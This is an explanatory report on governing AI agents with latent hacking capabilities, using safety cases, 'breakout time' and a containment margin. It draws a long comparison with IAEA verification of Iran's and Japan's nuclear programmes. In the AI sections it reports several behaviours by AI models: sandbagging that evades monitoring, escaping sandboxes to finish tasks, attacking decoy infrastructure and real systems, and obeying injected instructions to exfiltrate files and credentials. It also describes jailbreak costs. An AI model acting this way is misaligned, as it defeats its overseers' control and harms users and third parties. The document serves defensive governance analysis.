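# Governing AI agents whose dangerous capabilities are latent: safety cases, breakout time and containment margins

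## What a latent capability is and what a safety case must show about it

A latent capability is something that an AI agent has shown it can do, or could soon do again, but that a barrier currently prevents. An agent here means an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer. The idea comes from nuclear nonproliferation, where analysts call a state latent if it could build a bomb quickly but has not done so. It became a practical matter for AI in 2026, when developers began to release models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and relied on filters, isolation and access rules to keep most users from using that skill. The skill stays in the model, so developers, regulators and outside evaluators have to judge how long the barriers would last against someone trying to get around them, and whether anybody would notice in time to act.

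The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a clear example on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research section. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test was easier than attacking a well-run company would be, because no human defenders responded, one set of Windows protections was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI had intended.

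AISI ran all this with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. A safeguard is any measure that stops a capability from being used. OpenAI had released the same GPT-6 Astra model to customers in September with its safeguards on, so a customer who asks it to break into somebody's network should get a refusal or a block.

### Capability, permission and propensity

Capability is what an agent can do. Permission is what its operator allows and technically enables it to do in a given setting. Propensity is what the agent tends to do, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes it from capability in this way.

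OpenAI's figures show why capability, permission and propensity need separate terms. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, which measures a model's capability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It adds that the results reflect the access customers get through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work, and that the default product is configured differently. That difference is one of permission. To test propensity, OpenAI set up decoy targets around a very hard hacking task and watched whether the agent would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the stronger hacker, never did. Both ran without cyber safeguards in a simulated environment, so neither figure is a rate for normal use.

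Propensity can also distort measurements of capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduced benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and introversion, and found that differences in propensity predictably changed how systems with similar capabilities performed. An agent that holds back may therefore look less capable than it is. In the extreme case, called sandbagging, an agent deliberately underperforms on a test.

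A low propensity gives limited reassurance when the threat is a human attacker. Astra's clean record on the decoys is evidence about whether it would stray on its own initiative, but much weaker evidence about what it would do for a user who has found the right way to ask.

### What blocks a capability, and how it comes back

Developers usually combine several barriers. They train the model to refuse hacking requests. Classifiers, separate automated systems, check requests and outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. Isolation confines the agent to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems. Access rules determine which tools and how much help each user gets. Developers also guard the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, because anyone who holds a copy can run it without the other barriers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)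 lists encryption of saved copies among the company's protections for Astra.

These layers fail in different ways. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Anthropic, groups training and classifiers together as measures that shape only what an agent tends to do, and relies on sandboxes and network controls for hard limits on what it can reach. On one benchmark of prompt injection (hostile instructions slipped into what an agent reads), attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, so the protection is much weaker against a patient user than a casual one. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 tries. Because the instruction came from the legitimate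 user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the transfer.

A blocked capability can return in five ways: someone restores the permission, someone bypasses a safeguard, the isolation fails, someone retrains the weights, or the weights or an equivalent capability appears elsewhere.

Granting permission is the most ordinary of these, and it doesn't require anything to fail. OpenAI planned from the start to open Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber test so that they would have a real attacker's tools, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs the agents used that access against real systems. People can also grant permission out of habit. Anthropic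 found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of its requests.

Bypassing a safeguard usually means using a jailbreak, a prompt or method that makes a model do what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found one for every system it has tested, and that the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Suppressing a capability therefore does little to reduce it. AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Safeguards vary widely in strength, though. FAR.AI, a research organisation that attacks models to test them, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that breaking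 the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

Isolation can fail even when every component works to specification. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork runs code in an isolated virtual machine that allows traffic to a list of approved addresses, including Anthropic's servers, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's account key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, which the virtual machine allowed because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox simply to finish a task.

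Retraining a model requires access to its weights or to a service that adjusts them. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals from these models, and whoever runs the model can leave the classifiers switched off.

In the last route, a thief could copy the model's weights, or another developer could catch up with its own model. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Restrictions on a leading model still give defenders time to prepare, but on these figures that time is a matter of months and has been getting shorter.

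### Which safety arguments survive a demonstration

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In the paper's sketch, the scope records who can access the model, which safeguards are running, and how much the system can improve before the developer must write a new case.

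Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort safety arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control, or the safeguards argument), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). Deference means relying on credible AI advisers, which Clymer and colleagues expect to matter only for much more powerful systems.

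To show inability, the developer has to show that the model could not cause the harm even if it were available to everyone without restrictions. In practice, a red team, a group playing the attacker, works out how the harm could happen and designs safe proxy tasks that the model would have to master first. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of those tasks and shows that it still fails. This training is a form of elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. Without it, the model might fail a task it is able to do, only because it was prompted poorly.

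One clean success shows that a model has an ability, whereas even many failures leave some doubt about whether it lacks one. Once a model has broken into Zero Energy, its developer can no longer claim that it is unable to carry out that kind of attack, because the claim was about the model without its restrictions and AISI tested it in roughly that state. The developer can fairly object that the network had no live defenders, and argue that the model would fail against a company whose security staff were watching. That is a new inability argument about a harder target, and it needs its own evidence of failure under full elicitation. Such evidence is getting harder to trust. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection.

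*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) warns that a safety case that relies on what the agent lacks, such as credentials or a route to the internet, becomes weaker as agents become more autonomous, since an agent may acquire the missing access without anyone intending it. The Zero Energy agents, for example, started without credentials.

The demonstration leaves open whether the model will cause harm in its present setting. A model may be able to break into networks even if a particular product built on it, with its own users and filters, never leads to a break-in. Arguing that the product will not do so requires a safeguards argument. Clymer and colleagues require such an argument to show that neither users nor the model can evade the restrictions, and they make secure weights a precondition. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026)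 gives a shorter version with three claims: the system could cause serious harm but is restricted from using that capability, nobody will modify it so that it can, and nobody will steal its weights. Of the five routes, the first claim must cover renewed permission, bypass and failed isolation, the second must cover retraining, and the third must cover theft. None of them covers a rival model with the same skill, because a case about one product cannot. A regulator concerned with the overall level of danger therefore has to look beyond the product.

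A safety case can also argue that the model is trustworthy, using results like Astra's on the decoys as evidence. But deployment differs from testing. Users will collectively try more than any test team did, and a rare input that never came up in evaluation may come up in a product with millions of users. Trained refusals can be classed as either trustworthiness or a safeguard, since Clymer and colleagues count resistance to jailbreaks as trustworthy behaviour while developers list refusals among their safeguards. A safety case should count them only once.

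Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking whether a case still holds and to revoke approval when it does not. A jailbreak that goes unnoticed for a week can lead to harm within that week if the case rests on safeguards, but it does little harm if the case rests on a sound inability argument, because the model lacks the dangerous capability. A case about a latent capability therefore has to include an estimate of how soon harm could follow if the safeguards fail.

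### Breakout time and the containment margin

Nuclear analysts have long made such estimates. A state has nuclear latency if it has the expertise, facilities and people to make nuclear weapons quickly but has not made them. It need not intend to build weapons, since a wholly peaceful power programme can produce latency. Breakout time usually means how long the state would need, once it decided to go ahead, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. In 2023 a senior US defence official put Iran's at about 12 days. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies the term to states that have agreed to hold back AI development. It warns that breakout could be very quick where AI can automate AI research, and that rollback, the removal of a capability itself, looks difficult to verify. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the release of trained weights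 has no direct nuclear parallel.

For an AI agent, breakout time runs from the start of an attempt, or from the failure of a restriction, until the dangerous capability is usable. Detection time runs from the same starting point until someone able to act knows. Response time runs from then until the capability is blocked again. Put together:

containment margin = breakout time − (detection time + response time)

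If the margin is positive, the people in charge can close the gap before the capability is usable. If it is negative, the capability is usable for as long as the shortfall lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a similar condition for a pause between rival states, which is that the leader must respond to an alarm faster than the follower can catch up.

A capability can become usable some time before an agent uses it to cause harm. GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours inside Zero Energy fall in this period between breakout and harm. They are not a breakout time, because the safeguards were already off when timing began. The margin leaves this extra time out, and a defender may or may not get it.

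Detection time and response time also need separate figures. In 10 of 122 runs of one test, AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but that hour is the response time and doesn't show how long the activity had gone undetected. A measure that lengthens breakout time may also lengthen detection time. For example, the sealed machine around Cowork confined the agent but also blocked customers' security monitoring.

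A small example shows how the sum works. All its numbers are invented. A developer sells an agent with hacking requests blocked, and a red team needs 40 expert hours to find a universal jailbreak. The developer's monitoring would take two days to pick up such an attempt, and a fix would take one more, so detection and response come to three days. Turning expert hours into calendar days requires an assumption about the attacker:

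| Attacker (invented) | Expert hours per day | Breakout time | Containment margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, part time | 4 | 10 days | +7 days |
| One person, full time | 8 | 5 days | +2 days |
| Two people, full time | 16 | 2.5 days | −0.5 days |
| Five people, full time | 40 | 1 day | −2 days |

The safeguard is the same in every row. The margin reaches zero at 40 ÷ 3, or about 13 expert hours a day, which two determined people can exceed. Real work rarely divides this cleanly between people, so the last row is probably too pessimistic. Still, a developer who reports only the 40 hours leaves out how many expert hours an attacker can put in each day, and the margin depends on both.

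Published tests mostly measure the effort an attack takes. AISI needed 10 minutes of expert time to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. That is a roughly fortyfold improvement, but one full-time expert could still finish the work in a single working day. If detection and response together take longer than that, the containment margin is negative for both systems.

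The sum also covers only the first person to get past the safeguards. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, later users can break out in about the time it takes to read it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates misuse attempts that advance slowly under the safeguards until a jailbreak is published, then keep their progress and continue at the pace of an unprotected model. Each day the developer takes to respond therefore gives attempts already under way another day at the faster pace. If the weights are stolen or openly released, the developer no longer hosts the model and cannot patch it, so response time has no upper limit and the margin is negative however long the breakout took.

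## Iran's enrichment programme and the calculation of breakout time

Iran's nuclear programme made breakout time a familiar figure in politics. During the negotiations over the 2015 nuclear deal, members of the US Congress judged the terms largely by the breakout time they would produce, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Estimates of breakout time depend on quantities that inspectors can measure, mainly the number of centrifuges and the kilograms of uranium, so outsiders can recalculate the published estimates and see which assumptions affect them most.

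### From enrichment work to months

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope U-235, while weapons-grade uranium contains more than 90%. Iran raises the share with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. Analysts measure the effort in separative work units (SWU) and rate each centrifuge by the units it delivers in a year. The target is one significant quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, defines this as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium (20% U-235 or more), the amount is 25 kg of U-235, which allows for losses in manufacture.

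The estimate is then a division:

breakout time = (work for one significant quantity − work already done on the stockpile) ÷ work the centrifuges can do in a year

Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA deputy director-general, calculated Iran's breakout time shortly before the 2015 deal in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran had about 9,000 working IR-1s, its first type of centrifuge, each delivering up to 1 SWU a year. Dividing 5,000 by 9,000 gives 0.56 years, or between six and seven months.

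The same division gives results close to the other published figures. In the table below, the estimates for 18,000 and 6,500 machines are Heinonen's, and the rest come from the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*.

| IR-1 centrifuges running | 5,000 SWU at 1 SWU per machine per year | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 3.3 months | about 3 months |
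| 9,000 | 6.7 months | 6.8 months |
| 6,500 | 9.2 months | about 9 months |
| 6,104 | 9.8 months | 10 months |
| 5,060 | 11.9 months | 1 year |

The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the Wisconsin Project appears to have assumed both a lower output per machine and a smaller enrichment target, and the two differences cancel out. Its figures for how many IR-1s Iran would need to fuel its power reactor imply an output of about 0.79 SWU per machine per year. At that rate, 9,000 machines would do about 4,000 SWU of work in 6.8 months, not 5,000.

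These figures all leave out the stockpile. In early 2015 Iran held 7.5 to 8 tons of gas already enriched to 3.5%. When the Washington Institute counted that gas as the starting material, its estimate for 9,000 machines fell to three months, so more than half the work was already done. Although 3.5% is far from 90%, most of the work is in the early stages. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of U-235, and at 20% enrichment only four are left. The Arms Control Association estimates that a state at 20% has done about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

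### How the 2015 deal added months and how Iran took them away

Before an interim agreement in 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had produced about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, allowed Iran to operate only 5,060 IR-1s for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran also could not enrich above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of low-enriched gas, far too little for a weapon.

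The Obama administration said these limits gave a breakout time of about 12 months. Heinonen put the output of each IR-1 at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, which means 5,060 machines would need between 12 and 16 months starting from natural uranium. The permitted stockpile of 300 kg might shorten this by a month or two, since Heinonen estimated that 500 kg of 3.5% gas would cut a nine-month breakout to seven or eight months. The resulting range is roughly 10 to 15 months, so "about a year" was a fair summary, though a critic and a supporter could each have defended a different number.

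In 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal and reimposed sanctions. The limits held until May 2019, when Iran began to exceed them in steps. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020) estimated that breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months by February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6.

More powerful centrifuges and a more highly enriched stockpile then cut breakout time to weeks. By the late summer of 2022 Iran's operating capacity was about 16,600 SWU a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022), more than three times what the deal had allowed. Starting from natural uranium, Iran would still have needed 3.6 months to produce a significant quantity at that capacity. But it also held 332 kg of uranium enriched to 20%. If 90% of the work was already done, about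 500 SWU remained, which would take 11 days. A US defence official gave a figure of 12 days in 2023, but the close match is partly luck, since this rough calculation leaves out any losses and the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges. The calculation does show that the stockpile mattered more than the centrifuges. Tripling centrifuge capacity cut the estimate from a year to under four months, and the enriched stockpile then cut it to less than two weeks.

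Iran notified the IAEA before each of its early breaches, and the agency monitored and reported what followed. Iranian officials said they would return to compliance once the other parties met their obligations on sanctions. Detection time was close to zero, but breakout time still shrank because no government reversed the breaches. Heinonen had warned of this pattern, which he called "creep-out". He noted that Iran's stock of gas enriched to 3.5% should have stayed below 7.5 tons under the interim agreement, but no IAEA report after November 2013 had shown it below that level.

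### How the IAEA matches inspections to the material

The IAEA's safeguards are checks intended to detect a diversion of nuclear material in time and to deter states by the risk of early discovery. Unlike an AI developer's safeguards, they do not block anything. Inspectors compare records with physical material, take samples, and fit seals and cameras.

The time a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal components for a weapon depends on the kind of material, and the IAEA publishes estimates of this conversion time for each kind. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares these estimates with the agency's timeliness goals, which are its targets for how soon it should detect a diversion.

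| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors should visit. They can check low-enriched uranium far less often than bomb-usable material, because a state would still need most of a year to make it usable in a bomb. Uranium gas enriched to 20% or above is in the second row of the table, so once Iran began to stockpile it, the IAEA needed to detect any diversion within a month.

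Cochran objected that a one-month goal makes little sense for material that a state could convert in ten days, because it is too slow to catch the conversion and leaves no time for diplomacy. He added that inspections were less frequent than even these goals implied, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted. The IAEA's conversion times are deliberately pessimistic, however. They assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. A state that had not made these preparations would take longer, though outsiders might not know whether it had.

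Inspectors rely on seals, cameras and records to show that nothing has changed between visits. The IAEA calls an unbroken record of this kind "continuity of knowledge". If the record is broken, a camera installed later cannot show what left the building during the gap.

Ordinary inspections also depend on what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, parts of it close to research sites that the IAEA was inspecting (Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995). The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement adopted in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency can draw its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards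 agreement and the protocol in force.

Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Since then the IAEA has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests its centrifuges. The agency could still count the machines at declared enrichment plants, but it no longer knew how many existed elsewhere.

Even with good access, detecting and responding to a violation takes time. Heinonen treated the required breakout time as detection time plus the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance, which is the same idea as the containment margin. He estimated that the IAEA would notice an open violation within two weeks at worst, and that its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee it, would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran concealed the violation, laboratory analysis of samples would take at least two months and follow-up samples at least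 one more. Both delays are tolerable if breakout takes a year, but if it takes 12 days, the margin could be negative even for an open violation, since two weeks might pass before anyone outside Iran knew. Inspectors can shorten the delay by visiting more often. Crisis Group reports that the IAEA stepped up its checks at Fordow, Iran's deeply buried enrichment plant, after Iran made an undeclared change there, although Iran's atomic energy chief called the agency's account incorrect.

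### The strikes of June 2025 and the loss of access

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that, just before the attacks, Iran might have been able to enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week.

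The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed terms in Cairo in September for inspectors to return, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on the Iranian programme. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors entered the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June 2026 but had still seen none of the bombed sites, the IAEA's director general reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

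The IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile, for 13 June 2025, includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities by the agency's definition. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this and inferred the rest from Iran's declarations and past operating records. By November 2026 the agency had not checked the material for 17 months, although the timeliness goal is one month. The agency says it cannot report the stockpile's size, composition or location, and that it has lost continuity of knowledge over the nuclear material at the damaged sites.

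Some of the missing information concerns a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. On 13 November 2026 the agency told member states that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant and did not know its exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is inside a tunnel complex that was among the targets.

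The location of the uranium is also uncertain. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was in the Isfahan tunnels. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at an entrance, which may or may not have involved moving the uranium. After the June strikes, Iran Watch wrote that Iran might have moved some or all of the uranium before the bombing, or that debris might have buried it.

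Iran and the Western powers disagree about whether anything prevents inspectors from returning. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that allowing them would conflict with its security. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that, according to the IAEA, no technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Iran's worry is understandable, since an inspection that located the surviving uranium could also show an enemy where to strike. But the safeguards agreement contains no exception for this risk, and the IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026)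 reports that on 19 November the same four governments again accused Iran of "stonewalling".

The bombing probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, because it destroyed centrifuges and may have cut Iran off from its uranium. It also lengthened the IAEA's detection time, perhaps indefinitely for anything that happens away from Bushehr. Foreign intelligence services may make up for some of the lost detection ability. Iran Watch judged that the strikes had shown how thoroughly Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme. But outsiders cannot tell how much those services see, and no one can quantify the containment margin.

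### How far to trust the number

Critics have long complained that breakout time measures the wrong thing, because it covers only the time needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb. A state would still have to turn the uranium gas into metal, build the rest of the device and fit it to a missile. Former US officials have said this could take about a year. An Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 gave six months for the material and about two years for a finished weapon. The Arms Control Association warns that treating breakout time as a deadline can make the danger look more immediate than it is and supply an argument for military action.

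Breakout time is usually defended on the grounds that producing the material is the hardest step and the one outsiders can best observe. Much of the remaining work on a weapon could be done in ordinary-sized laboratories during enrichment, so inspectors who waited for signs of it might see nothing. It makes sense to base the warning on material production, provided that nobody assumes the time to respond ends once the material has been produced.

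The choice of one bomb's worth as the threshold is harder to defend. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argues that a single significant quantity is not a meaningful threshold in a real attempt, and the Arms Control Association agrees that one untested weapon would be a poor deterrent. A state that wanted several would need longer. In late 2021, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* estimated that Iran could have enough for a third weapon after about 3.5 months but would need six months for a fourth, because it would be using up its enriched stock. By mid-2025 this objection was much weaker, because the stock had grown so large that Iran could produce enough for five weapons in about a week.

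Breakout time also measures what a state can do, regardless of what it intends. Iran's fell from a year to between three and six months by June 2020, while the US State Department still judged that Iran was not working on a weapon. Limits on capacity are useful because a government's intentions can change faster than it can build centrifuges.

The most damaging criticism of published breakout estimates is that they usually assume a dash at plants inspectors already know about, whereas the US intelligence community has long regarded hidden plants as the main threat. Analysts call the use of hidden plants "sneak-out". A state could, for example, produce low-enriched uranium at a declared plant and then take it to a small undeclared one. Heinonen considered this the hardest violation to detect, and pointed out that the IAEA had never been able to confirm that Iran's declarations were complete.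 Centrifuge plants are also easy to hide. Iran Watch estimates that about 1,500 centrifuges would fit in the area of an ice hockey rink.

After the June strikes, Iran Watch estimated how long secret plants of different sizes would need to enrich enough uranium for five weapons. The estimates are theoretical minimums and exclude the time needed to build a plant and install the machines.

| Starting material | Plant with 3,132 centrifuges | Plant with 1,044 centrifuges |
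|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 15 days | 45 days |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 153 days | 473 days |
| Natural uranium | 496 days | 1,535 days |

The longest time in the table is about a hundred times the shortest. Cutting the number of centrifuges to a third triples the time. Removing the 60% uranium multiplies it by about ten, and removing both the 60% and the 5% uranium multiplies it by more than thirty. So the stockpile limits in the 2015 deal were useful against secret plants too. A hidden plant that had to start from natural uranium would have to stay hidden for more than a year, and on any day an insider could talk or someone could make a mistake. This argument holds only while inspectors can account for the enriched stock, which they could do in 2016 but cannot do now.

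Iran may also have the centrifuges it would need. Its centrifuge production has not been monitored since 2021, so Iran Watch could only guess how many were in storage. If Iran had made 10% more than it installed at declared sites, it would have over 1,300 spare advanced centrifuges, more than enough for the smaller plant in the table. Nearly 4,000 others were installed but not running at the time of the strikes, and some may be salvageable.

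Because the results depend so heavily on the scenario, a single figure suggests false precision. *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (Defense One, 2020) gives no figure, stating that nobody speculating in public knew the current number. Estimates can also change suddenly. In February 2020 the Institute for Science and International Security noted that Iran was close to having enough low-enriched uranium to skip one of four enrichment steps, which would shorten breakout time significantly. Even so, the Defense One article states with certainty that breakout time was longer than before the deal. The direction of change and the rough size were often clear when the exact figure was not. That is enough for most policy decisions, which depend much more on whether breakout would take two weeks or a year than on whether it would take 11 months or 13.

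### What the method needs in order to work

When breakout estimates worked for Iran, they did so because enrichment was both slow and measurable. A uranium bomb requires enrichment, which takes a known amount of work, and each additional weapon needs its own enriched material. Bypassing an AI model's restrictions involves no comparable step, because once a jailbreak is published, later attackers can use it without repeating the first attacker's work.

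The estimate also needs a declared and verified starting point. In 2015 Heinonen asked for a baseline covering all of Iran's nuclear material and the number and location of all its centrifuges. Inspectors lost track of centrifuge production in February 2021 and of the enriched stock in June 2025. Without that information, the estimate could be anything from weeks to years, and a better formula would not narrow it. Inspectors would have to rebuild the baseline from whatever Iran shows them, with no continuous record to check it against. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if it knew how a developer's main product was restricted but not how many copies of the model existed or who could run them without restrictions.

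Finally, someone has to be able to respond within the estimated breakout time. Heinonen allowed one or two weeks for the IAEA's board to take formal action after a confirmed violation. The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, over failures to cooperate that went back to 2019. The United States and its three European partners then waited until September 2026 to propose the formal step that the IAEA's statute requires after such a finding. They said they had been patient to give Iran further chances to comply. Governments would presumably move faster against an open dash for a bomb, and Israel began bombing one day after the board's finding. But the formal process took 15 months to get from that finding to the proposal, longer than the year of breakout time that the 2015 deal was meant to provide.

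## Japan and South Africa: verifying a capability that is kept and one that was dismantled

Inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, but they have done much better in Japan and South Africa. Japan relies on restriction. It keeps plants and plutonium that could supply a weapons programme, and lets inspectors check that they do not. South Africa attempted rollback and achieved part of it. After building six bombs, it took them apart and then had to convince inspectors that it had declared all its nuclear material.

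### Japan's plants and plutonium

Japan can enrich uranium and separate plutonium, the two usual routes to bomb material. At Rokkasho, in the north of the main island, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) runs a centrifuge plant that makes low-enriched uranium for power stations. The World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* gives the plant's operating capacity as 150,000 SWU a year, while the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Enrichment plant in Rokkasho prepares to resume operations* (2025) gives 112,500. Either figure is at least six times the capacity Iran was operating in 2022. If one significant quantity takes 5,000 SWU, as assumed for Iran, Japan's breakout time starting with only natural uranium would be 12 to 16 days. The real time would be longer because JNFL would have to rearrange a plant built for low enrichment.

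Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and reprocessing chemically separates it from the used fuel. Japan reprocessed fuel at a pilot plant in Tokai from 1977 to 2009 and is now decommissioning the plant. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) planned to open a much larger plant at Rokkasho in 2008, but technical faults and new safety rules delayed it. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), which supervises plutonium policy, expects JNFL to finish construction by March 2027 and recover up to 0.6 tons of plutonium in the following year. Output should reach 3.2 tons a year by fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026).

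JNFL designed the plant so that plutonium comes out mixed half and half with uranium oxide, ready for a fuel factory next door. The mixture is only a modest obstacle to making a weapon, since the IAEA's conversion time for it is one to three weeks, not much longer than for pure plutonium metal.

At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tons of separated plutonium, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). About 9.9 tons were in Japan, and the rest was in Britain and France, where Japanese utilities had sent used fuel for reprocessing. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, so the domestic stock is more than 1,200 significant quantities. Japan's stated policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose and to reduce the total. That will be difficult once the Rokkasho reprocessing plant opens, since operators expect plutonium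 to take about four years to get from the plant to a power station as fuel.

### What the broader conclusion certifies

In June 2026 the IAEA again drew its broader conclusion for Japan, covering 2025. The Cabinet Office says the agency based this on finding no indication that Japan had diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities. For 2024, the IAEA drew the same conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both required agreements in force.

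The conclusion covers one past year, and finding no indications is weaker than proof that nothing happened. It does not cover how fast Japan could build a weapon or what a later government might want. Cochran's objection to the one-month detection goal also applies to Japan's plutonium, so the containment margin for a secret diversion could be negative. Other governments can still take some reassurance from Japan's long inspection record and the further work a usable arsenal would require.

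The finding depends on a great deal of inspection. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority counted 1,954 person-days of national inspection in 2025. Three reprocessing facilities accounted for 717 of them, although none of the three separated any plutonium that year. The IAEA, working with Japanese officials, also made 89 checks that plants matched their declared designs. At Rokkasho, inspectors can learn the layout before regular production begins, which is much easier than reconstructing it afterwards.

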